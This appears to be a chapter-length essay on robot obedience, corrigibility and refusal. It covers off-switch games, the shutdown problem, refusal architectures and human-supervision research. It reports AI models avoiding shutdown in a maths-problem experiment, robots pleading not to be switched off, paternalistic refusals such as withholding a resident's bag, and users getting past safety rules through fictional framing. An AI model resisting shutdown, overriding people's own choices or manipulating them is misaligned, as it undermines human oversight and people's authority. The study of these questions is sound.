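The off-switch game lasts one round, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and learns from them. Each action has features, such as how long it takes or how much noise it makes. The human gives each feature a weight, and an action's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. She knows the weights, but the robot does not. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or takes another action that it expects to be better for her.

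A rational human always orders the best action, while a noisily rational human orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/β), where a higher β means more mistakes. Given two options worth 4 and 2, the noisily rational human picks the better one about 98% of the time when β is 0.5 and about 73% when β is 2.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience, O, as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the average extra value it produces compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so a robot has to disobey sometimes to produce more value than following every order would.

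The best possible robot picks the action with the highest average value across all the weights the human might have, counting each set of weights in proportion to how likely it is given her orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it is itself blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational.

A rational human orders an action only if it is the best one for her, so each order rules out any weights that would make another action better. Her latest order is the best action under all the weights that remain. It is therefore also the best on average, and the robot should obey it.

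For the converse, suppose the best robot obeys every order, so its Δ is always zero. As it receives more orders, its estimate of her weights approaches the truth. Its Δ must then approach the difference in value between the best possible orders and the orders she gives. Since Δ is zero, there is no such difference, so she is rational. This half of the proof assumes that the robot did not rule out her true weights at the start and that her way of giving orders does not change.

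The best robot needs a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues simulated a simpler one that uses maximum likelihood, picking the weights under which the orders it has received are most probable. In the simulation, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features, and β was 2. Its Δ was positive and rose towards the maximum. Its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were right. With a more error-prone human, Δ rose more slowly but ended up higher. The rise was slower because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

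These results assume that the robot knows which features matter to her. When Milli and colleagues left some out of the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and its Δ could turn negative, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that obeyed blindly. Suppose a resident can reach the dining room by a short, a medium or a long route, and orders the medium one because it passes the garden. If the robot's model contains only distance, the medium route is never the best choice, since someone who dislikes walking would take the short route and someone who enjoys it would take the long one. The robot will therefore tend to treat her order as a mistake.

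When the researchers instead added irrelevant features to the robot's model, the robot became more obedient than with a correct model, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order at least as readily as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's weights. It obeys if any weights would make the order best, provided that the designers set a suitable limit on how large the weights can be. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it also behaves the same way if it is wrong about β, because a wrong β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change which action ranks highest.

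A robot can also use its readiness to follow first orders to test whether its model is missing features. It obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This test improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

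The simulated humans made the kind of random mistakes that the robot expected, but real people's mistakes are often systematic. A changed order may not be a mistake at all. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person can look irrational to a robot just because the robot makes her choose between things she cannot compare. A resident may be unable to rank an afternoon with her sister against a concert. If the robot insists on an answer, she may choose her sister this week and the concert next week. The robot then infers that she is unreliable and becomes less willing to obey her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to tell a robot that they cannot rank two options.

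### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

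| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to approve only when she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. A perfectly rational human who shares all the assistant's goals is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

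Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. Otherwise, giving the human more information can make the best assistant ask her less often, and so can letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages. But if the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is a good reason to build robots that explain what they have detected when they ask for a decision.

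A robot's request for permission can warn a human of danger, but only if the human understands it as a warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, in which case the action is worth −840 on average, and a 70% chance that the action is safe and worth +430. The expected value is +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, the robot proceeds without asking.

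If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had detected a danger, she would stop it immediately. Tong recommends making questions credible, for example by keeping them rare enough to be informative. If a robot asks about everything, its questions are useless as warnings. The operator could also learn from experience that the robot's fast retrievals bring down stacks, but some stacks would have to fall first.

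### Keeping shutdown possible

The robots in these models defer when they expect deferring to produce a better result. Other researchers want a robot that lets people correct it or shut it down even when it expects a worse result, a property they call corrigibility. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets three requirements: an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

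Thornley proves that these requirements conflict under conditions that seem harmless, one of which is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself. If the agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and if it prefers the button to be pressed, it will try to get someone to press it. An agent that cares enough about results to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

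Benavoli and colleagues would avoid this by giving a shutdown order lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five values, in order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible changes, and the task itself. In the one-round version of Nayebi's model, the robot always waits for the human's decision, regardless of what either of them knows or how often the human errs.

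This guarantees human control but not good results. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. A robot that waits for approval can still do harm on average if the human approves bad actions, and a beneficial robot may resist shutdown. Nayebi's design ensures that the human benefits on average only under further assumptions, including that she switches the robot off whenever her information suggests that this would be better. Few supervisors are that vigilant, and none could approve every movement a robot makes.

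*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, represents the decision to obey a shutdown order and the shutdown itself as separate events. This suits a robot that is halfway through lifting someone and cannot safely stop at once.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that existing arguments and evidence show how hard it would be to shut down a system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling these models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% in one and 2% in another, but only to 72% in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining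 how to comply.

These were software agents solving maths problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about robots, but it suggests that shutdown instructions need to be very clear. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions make systems perform worse. A care home might accept a slower robot to get a reliable stop button, but the loss of speed would be harder to justify if the robot rarely resisted shutdown anyway.

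### One human and one set of interests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work, but a care-home robot has to deal with more than one person from its first day. If a resident orders hot baths and a nurse orders cool ones, a robot that treats their orders as coming from one person may settle on a lukewarm bath that neither wants. It could learn each person's preferences separately, but it would still need to know whose order to follow.

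In these games, other people matter only as far as the human cares about them. If a resident asks the robot to play the radio loudly at midnight, her neighbour's sleep does not count unless she minds keeping him awake. A designer could add the neighbour's interests to the calculation, but would then have to decide how much his sleep counts against her music. Benavoli and colleagues note that work on these games starts from the utilitarian view that a robot should maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. They adopt this view for their analysis without endorsing it.

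The models also leave out a person's right to decide for himself even when he is mistaken. Suppose a resident asks for a second slice of cake. Second slices give him indigestion, and he has often told the robot that he regrets them. The robot correctly predicts that he will regret this one too, so the best robot in Milli and colleagues' model brings him fruit instead. This is a better result by his own preferences, but he would still have good reason to be annoyed, because he is entitled to decide what he eats.

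Including a person's wish to make their own choices in the robot's estimate of U helps, but it treats self-determination as one more benefit that the robot can weigh against others. A person's right to decide about their own belongings would then depend on how confident the robot was. In the newspaper example, suppose that the robot is 90% sure and that the resident errs 30% of the time. Throwing the papers out is worth 7 and asking is worth 5.7. If making the decision herself is worth 2 to the resident, asking is worth 7.7 and the robot should ask. But if the robot becomes 99% sure, throwing the papers out is worth 9.7 and asking only about 8.9, even with the extra 2, so the robot should throw them out without asking.

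### Authority and knowledge

People defer to someone either because that person knows more or because that person has the authority to decide. A patient takes the dose her doctor recommends because the doctor knows more about medicine. If she learns that the doctor misread her chart, she no longer has that reason. A decorator who thinks his client has chosen an ugly green still paints her living room that color. He may have better taste, and she may even come to agree with him, but the decision is hers because it is her house.

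The robot in Milli and colleagues' model treats every order as evidence of what the human wants, and orders influence it less as it learns. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best action for the human, which the robot could by then have worked out for itself. This is good use of evidence, but it is not deference to authority. Neth makes a related distinction between learning and deferring. Rob could ask Alice about the hotel, hear her say no and book it anyway, using her answer as information without letting her decide.

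Authority does not depend on being right, so it needs other limits. A client can choose the colour of her walls but cannot order the decorator to paint her neighbour's door. Likewise, a resident has more authority over her own newspapers and meals than over what affects her neighbour's sleep. The home has authority over other matters, such as safety rules that protect everyone.

Guide dogs show how authority and knowledge can work together. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses them to argue against robots that only obey. The handler chooses where to go, but the dog refuses to step into the road if a car is coming. The handler cannot see the car and would almost certainly stop if she knew about it, so the dog's disobedience serves her own plan. The man who wants more cake differs from her because he already knows about the indigestion.

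A robot that knows something its principal does not should therefore normally tell her first, if there is time. The bath robot can tell the resident that the water is at 48 degrees, which she cannot feel for herself. If she still wants the bath knowing this, the remaining conflict is between her authority over her own body and the nurses' authority to set safety rules. Better predictions of what she will enjoy cannot settle that conflict. Mirsky similarly wants robots to balance respect for a person's autonomy against safety, though how a robot should refuse a command is a further question.

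Lexical priority respects authority better than a bonus for self-determination does, because the robot's confidence can never outweigh it. But giving this priority to every order would be dangerous, since a robot would have to scald someone if its principal insisted. Giving it only to orders to stop is much easier to defend. When a person stops a robot by mistake, the usual result is an unfinished task that someone can restart. The main exceptions are cases like the half-finished lift, where the robot should reach a safe position before it stops.

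## How a robot can refuse a command

A robot that has good reason to refuse a command needs a way to detect that reason and explain it to the person who gave the command. Non-compliance means deliberately refusing a command the robot has understood, so it does not include mishearing a command or breaking down halfway through a task.

### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a refusal mechanism for DIARC, a software architecture for robots that take spoken orders. Before accepting an order to do X, the robot should check five conditions:

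1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

The first three are uncontroversial, since a robot with a broken arm should not try to carry a tray. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, defend the other two by imagining robots that ignore them. One follows a care-home resident to her room when it was supposed to stay in the common area. When a building contractor asks for one more plank, another robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor had the authority to ask for a plank, but not to take one from the neighbour.

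DIARC combines these two conditions in a rule for adopting goals:

obligatory(X) and not permissible(not X) ⇒ goal(X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it has an obligation to do X and no permission to leave X undone. An obligation normally rules out such permission, but DIARC derives the two separately, so the robot can have both. An obligation arises when someone with the right role wants X. A supervisor can create one for ordinary goals, but only an administrator can create one for certain reserved goals. Permission to leave X undone comes from a set of norms. The demonstration used only one, which allows any agent to omit an unsafe action. An action counted as unsafe if it could harm anyone, including the robot.

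In the demonstration, a person ordered a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall, to walk forward on a desk. The robot had no information about the edge, so it adopted the goal. Its walking program then switched on the sonar, which detected no surface ahead, and the goal failed. The robot refused, explained that there was no support ahead, and stored that fact. When the person repeated the order, the robot did not adopt the goal. Under one of its rules, walking a metre forward with no support ahead could harm it, so the action was now unsafe and the robot was permitted to omit it.

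The person then said, "I will catch you." The rule about harm applies only if the robot knows of no exception, and this promise was an exception. The robot could no longer conclude that walking was unsafe, so it was no longer permitted to refuse, but it still had its obligation to the person. At the next order it walked off the desk, and the person caught it.

Briggs and Scheutz call this robot "credulous" in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, published in Scientific American. It had no way to check whether the person was able or willing to catch it, and someone malicious could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The risk is greater when someone else would get hurt. Suppose a robot is holding a resident upright and refuses to let go because she might fall. If a carer across the room calls out, "I've got her," a robot that believes every such statement will let go and drop the resident.

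A robot that believed nobody would also be a poor helper, because people often know things its sensors cannot detect. It might do better to check claims where possible, for example by looking for the carer's hands, and to require more evidence when the speaker would not be the one harmed if the claim were false.

### Intelligent disobedience

The Nao judged each order separately. In 2021 Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed a model of intelligent disobedience that also considers the plan behind an order. Mirsky gives the example of a guide robot whose handler tells it to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot use safely. If she is on her way to a pharmacy, the model's five steps are:

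1. Global objectives: the robot has a standing goal of keeping her safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out that she wants to reach the pharmacy.
3. Plan recognition: it infers from the turn that she means to use the dangerous crossing.
4. Consistency check: it finds that this plan conflicts with keeping her safe.
5. Mediation: it suggests another route, asks what she wants or, if necessary, refuses.

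Briggs and Scheutz's robot would probably take the turn without comment and refuse only at the kerb. The guide robot saves its handler a wasted walk by speaking up earlier, but it has to guess her plan, and she may only want to visit a café before the crossing. If it guesses wrong, mentioning the crossing delays her by a few seconds, while refusing to turn keeps her from the café. The less certain a robot is about a person's plan, the more it should rely on talking to them.

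Mirsky also sets out what disobedience would look like at six levels of autonomy:

| Level | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|
| 0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1: support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
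| 3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| 5: full autonomy | A system that runs a farm switches to a crop outside its original mission |

Mirsky finds that level 3 disobedience occurs mainly in vehicles, because navigation has clear goals, definite rules and reliable sensor data. Levels 4 and 5 are uncommon in current systems.

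The scale uses one name for very different acts. The vacuum cleaner refuses to act, and its owner can pick up the animal and restart the machine. The grammar checker changes a document against its user's decision, and the warehouse robot breaks a limit that someone set to protect people. A mistaken refusal usually leaves a task undone, whereas a mistaken intervention can cause a new harm, so a robot should need much stronger grounds to intervene than to refuse. The grammar checker's change, at level 1, seems harder to justify than the vacuum cleaner's refusal, at level 2, which suggests that a machine's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how far it may disobey.

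Mirsky recommends that researchers start with fully cooperative settings, such as guiding, in which the robot and the person have the same goals. Researchers should also define clearly where the robot may act by itself, and human designers should keep ultimate control. These limits don't settle what the user controls, since designers could keep full control of a robot that its owner cannot overrule.

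### Which refusals a person may override

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, try to determine when the user should make the final decision. In their life-cycle for a command, the robot checks whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it would interfere with more important work. If the robot refuses at any stage, it gives its reasons. The user may then try to override the refusal, and the robot considers the command again.

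When a robot refuses a command, the explanation it should give depends on why it refused. If the task failed, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. If it refused for safety, it should provide a safety analysis. If it refused because of a norm, it should state the norm and its purpose, and if it refused for efficiency, it should show which responsibilities it put first. To override a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability. If a norm is involved, she and the robot must also discuss it.

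Slavkovik and colleagues do not want a robot to run through all this for every order, because that would be slow. A robot could start the checks only in certain circumstances, such as when an order interrupts another task or the battery is low. They summarise the user's power to override as follows:

| Reason for refusal | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
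| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The most surprising entry allows users to override a refusal to break the law. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They conclude that a person may make a machine violate a norm if she understands the violation and accepts liability for it. One of their examples is a robot taxi whose passenger demands an illegal U-turn to get to hospital faster. If the road is clear, the case for obeying is strong. A human driver might well make the turn, and a car that never broke a traffic rule would take away discretion that people sometimes need.

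The paper's table lets users override refusals made on ethical grounds. This is much less plausible for another of the paper's examples, an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which the paper classes as a conscientious objection. The user's acceptance of liability does nothing for the victims until someone catches him and makes him pay. A rich user could also treat liability as a price for breaking the law. Whether an override can transfer the maker's liability to the user is a separate legal question.

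It would be better to ask who the violation would harm. The passenger's informed decision should count for a lot if she bears nearly all the risk, but if strangers bear it, her willingness to pay them later should not be enough. This is the approach to physical danger in the table, where Slavkovik and colleagues argue that nearby workers cannot consent to a risk as the operator can. Recipients of phishing emails have not consented either, although the harm to them is financial.

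The ban on overriding refusals that protect others is therefore justified, but it assumes that the robot has identified a real danger. Suppose a hospital robot blocks a doorway during a fire and refuses to move because its camera mistakes a coat on the floor for a person. A nurse can see the mistake, but if she cannot override the refusal, the robot endangers everyone behind it. Slavkovik and colleagues allow overrides partly because they accept that machines are sometimes wrong.

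The nurse is correcting a factual mistake, not accepting a risk on someone else's behalf, and a robot should let people make such corrections even when others' safety is at stake. But a correction can be false, just as the promise "I will catch you" can be. The robot could ask a second person to confirm, or creep forward while checking whether the coat moves.

The ban also needs a threshold for danger. Almost any movement near people could harm one of them, and that possibility alone makes the movement unsafe under Briggs and Scheutz's rule. A robot that combined their rule with this ban would hardly ever move, and nobody could make it move.

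The table allows a user to override a robot's refusal when the danger is to the user. But Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, and they say its blind owner should have no choice. One way to reconcile the two is to count her "go" as an override only after the robot has told her about the car.

### Beer and cigarettes

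A robot is paternalistic when it goes against a person's wishes for that person's own good. Slavkovik and colleagues mention a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. They count this among the refusals a person could most reasonably reject. Under their table, the owner could override it because the danger is to himself.

There are good reasons for a robot to bring its owner a beer when he asks. He is an adult at home, beer is legal, and he could get it himself if he can walk to the fridge. If he can't, refusing is more serious because the robot then decides whether he drinks at all. People who depend most on robots have the fewest other ways to get what a robot refuses them, so they can lose a choice under a rule that would only annoy other owners.

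Addiction complicates the case because a person may want a drink and also want not to want it. Suppose the owner told the robot last week, when he was sober, not to bring him beer in the evening even if he asked. A refusal would then follow his own earlier decision. It would enforce someone else's decision if the manufacturer had decided that alcoholics should not drink, or if his daughter had changed the settings without telling him. The owner should be able to cancel even his own instruction, perhaps with a day's delay, or he would lose the right to change his mind.

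*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies Mirsky and Stone's five steps to a similar case. Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression, lives in a care home that forbids smoking, and he misses cigarettes. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke.

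The robot's global objective is Mohammed's physical and mental health, and its local objective is to help him relax. Bringing the bag he asked for could make his breathing worse, but a refusal could deepen his depression. The robot refuses and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. If a visitor made the same request, Paster and colleagues would have the robot say more briefly that smoking is not allowed.

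The researchers recognise that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. The robot settled on cigarettes because its model of stress relief included only gum, meditation and smoking. They also admit that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his.

This second admission undermines the refusal. The home can forbid smoking indoors because smoke affects other people, but that does not give it the authority to decide whether Mohammed may have his own bag. The robot could bring the bag, remind him of the rule and offer to go outside with him. If he then lit a cigarette indoors, it could call a nurse. His breathing problems are a good reason to warn him in private, but they do not entitle the robot to keep his belongings from him.

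### How people react when a robot objects

A refusal achieves little if people just repeat the order until the robot gives in. To test how people respond to a robot's objections, Briggs and Scheutz had a Nao robot finish building a red tower of drinks cans in front of each participant and say it was proud of its work. The participant then had to order the robot to knock down towers. In one group, the robot always complied. In the other, it objected to the first three orders to knock down the red tower and obeyed the fourth. It first said that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it, and finally knelt and made sobbing noises. Everyone in the first group had the red tower knocked down, but 12 of the 23 people in the second group left it standing.

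People's reluctance did not depend on hearing a voice. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, repeated the experiment with 42 participants, mostly students. The robot spoke its objections to half of them and showed them to the other half on a laptop screen, with a sad-face symbol instead of sobs. Eight of 21 people spared the red tower after spoken protests and 11 of 21 after written ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants had to knock down only one of three towers, so they could easily spare the red one and still complete the task. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the study tested people's reactions and not a robot's ability to decide when to object.

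A robot can also protest against being switched off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to plan a week and play a question game with a Nao robot. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds to try after a plea and under 5 seconds without one. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will.

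These results should both encourage and worry designers. The robot's plea discouraged people from using the off switch, even though it contained no information about danger. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes similar experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, in which people were more likely to feel guilty about shaking a robot if it cried or widened its eyes. A company could use such displays to stop customers from turning off a product. A robot that objects to an order should give a reason the person can check, such as the lack of support ahead, and should not claim to be afraid.

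The wording of a refusal also matters. In an experiment by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, with two people playing the board game Battleship. One player left the room, and the other asked the robot either for a hint on how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

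The robot's likeability clearly fell only when it rebuked the player for asking for a hint. Participants found that response too harsh, and there was weaker evidence that they found the mild question about the wallet not harsh enough. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, and that a robot in doubt should be gentle if it wants people to like it. But being liked is not always the main aim, and a clear "no" is better than a tactful question when someone is about to be hurt.

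A second experiment, with 118 people, varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person it refused. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. A company could make refusals more popular by giving its robots male voices, but it would be catering to a prejudice.

### Questions that imply consent

A robot can mislead people by asking for clarification, even though asking seems safer than refusing. If someone tells a robot to punch a student and it asks which one, it appears willing to punch at least one of them. A robot that would never punch anyone can still give this impression, because the software that resolves ambiguous words often runs before the software that checks whether an act is permissible.

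Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such questions on 58 people. Participants first watched a video showing that a computer in a laboratory was running a colleague's experiment. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. In a second video, half saw a man tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and half saw him tell it to knock over "the computer". In both versions, the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Participants then repeated both ratings.

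People's ratings of how willing the robot was to do damage, and of how acceptable they themselves found the damage, both rose more in the group that heard about knocking over a computer. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The results were more than 300 times as likely if the two groups really differed as if they did not.

However, the two groups heard different orders. Jackson and Williams point out that the man's order, or just the repeated mention of knocking over a computer, could have caused the change. The study also measured only what people said immediately afterwards, so it does not show that anyone would behave worse or that the effect would last.

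In a follow-up, Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed the order of the checks in DIARC. The robot first lists everything that an ambiguous command could mean. It simulates each possibility in a temporary copy of its model of the world and looks for forbidden actions, forbidden results and practical obstacles. What it does next depends on how many possibilities pass:

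- If none pass, it refuses and explains what is wrong with each.
- If one passes, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it.
- If several pass, it asks the person to choose among them.

Suppose there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot must not move. If someone says "get the vase", the robot announces that it will get the plastic one and explains why it cannot get the other. This saves time, but the robot could be wrong if the person meant a third vase that it had not seen. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when a mistake would be serious. Their method also works poorly with an order like "take the thing to the place", which can have thousands of meanings.

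In a test of the new method, 80 people watched a man ask a robot to steal "the cash box" from an office that contained two. For half of them, the robot asked which box he meant. For the other half, it said it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. Those who saw the refusal thought the robot was more intelligent and its response more appropriate. They also considered the theft less permissible, and the evidence for this difference was strong (a Bayes factor of about 19).

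Everyone in this experiment heard the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the difference. But nobody rated the theft before watching the video, so the robot's question may have weakened people's objection to stealing, or its refusal may have strengthened it. Either way, a robot should check whether an act is permissible before asking for details.

### Building the moral check

In the cash-box video, the robot refused because the man said "steal", and stealing was on its list of forbidden actions. If he had said "fetch me the cash box", the rule might not have applied. To recognise the theft, the robot would have needed information about who owned the box and whether the man had permission to take it. Much of the difficulty of machine ethics, the study of how to give machines ethical principles for their own decisions, is in connecting rules to situations like this.

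People can inspect explicit rules, and a robot can cite them when it refuses a command. The rules can also sit in a separate component that checks plans made elsewhere. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed such a component for armed robots, an "ethical governor" that vetoes a proposed action if it violates a prohibition or fails to meet an obligation. Other designs simulate what people and machines nearby will do next, so they can also catch indirect harms. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a robot will obey its rules, but such a proof does not show that the rules are good or that the robot has perceived the situation correctly.

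Narayanan argues that hard-wired rules conflict with the idea of an intelligent, autonomous machine. They leave a robot with no course of action when it meets a situation nobody programmed it for, or when every available action causes some harm. He reviews several alternatives, including case-based reasoning, which compares a new problem with earlier ones, and fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of wrongness. He suggests that robots may need an ethics based on measurement, whereas human moral reasoning is largely qualitative. Measurement would let a robot choose the least bad option, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh different harms, such as a broken hip and an hour's loss of privacy.

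Engineers can train a robot on examples of how people behave, or on people's judgements of what it should do, instead of writing rules for it. This may help it handle cases no rule covers. But according to Briggs and colleagues, a robot trained this way cannot justify a refusal by citing a principle, because it never learned or stored one. It may also learn people's bad habits. Some researchers therefore combine learning with explicit norms.

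Some robots, including Google DeepMind's recent ones, plan with language models. Because these models are trained on a great deal of text about theft, medicine and hot water, such a robot may recognise that fetching the cash box would be stealing even if nobody uses the word. It can also suggest dangers that the engineers never listed and discuss a refusal in ordinary language. Briggs and colleagues warned against purely neural text generation for robots when GPT-3 was current. Models have since improved enormously, but a fluent explanation still needs checking because it may not give the real cause of the refusal.

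If a model can follow a subtle explanation, a clever lie may also mislead it. Mirsky notes that users get round language models' safety rules by presenting harmful requests as hypothetical or fictional, and warns that people could make a machine ignore its safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey. She suggests a second layer of protection. One possibility would be for the language model to interpret the order and propose a plan, which a separate component with a few explicit rules could veto. Arguing with the model would not change those rules, although a user might still mislead the component about the facts.

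A more basic objection is that robots should not make moral judgements at all. They do not understand why theft is wrong, and a single company's moral views could govern millions of homes. Briggs and Scheutz themselves describe robots as "sophisticated mechanical tools for which humans must take responsibility". This objection is easy to answer for many refusals. When a robot declines to heat a bath above the nurses' limit, the nurses have made the moral judgement and the robot only applies it.

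The objection is stronger when the robot has to decide whether a rule applies, for example whether taking the cash box is theft or whether Mohammed's bag counts as cigarettes. The robot should usually leave that judgement to a person if someone suitable is available and waiting does no harm, but a guide robot at a crossing cannot always wait. If its designers left out any check on orders and it steps into the road as a result, they have still made a moral decision about its handler's safety.

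## Why human supervisors miss robot errors

A robot can leave a difficult judgement to a person only if that person is ready to make it. In the care home, a carer with a tablet may watch the robot run 500 baths without a fault, then have a second or two to notice that the next one is too hot. Psychologists studied monitoring jobs like this one long before there were robots to supervise, and found that even skilled and motivated people do them badly.

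### The ironies of automation

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support.

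One of the operator's remaining tasks is to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator taking over in an emergency has no time for that.

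The other task is to watch for faults. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She concluded that alarms have to detect the faults, which raises the question of who will notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

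Even an alert supervisor may be unable to judge a robot's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If they don't, it is unclear whether she or the computer is more likely to be right.

Bainbridge also worried that operators of the first automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which later operators would not have. Care homes may face the same problem. Today's carers have bathed and lifted people themselves, so they can tell when a lift looks wrong, but a carer who has only supervised robots may not be able to.

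### Measurements since 1983

Later experiments support most of this. Eric Greenlee and colleagues (2018) asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they missed more hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they noticed.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. A person may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine when it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) measured the first kind in a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to flag certain events, the people using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, although their instruments showed everything they needed. People working without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

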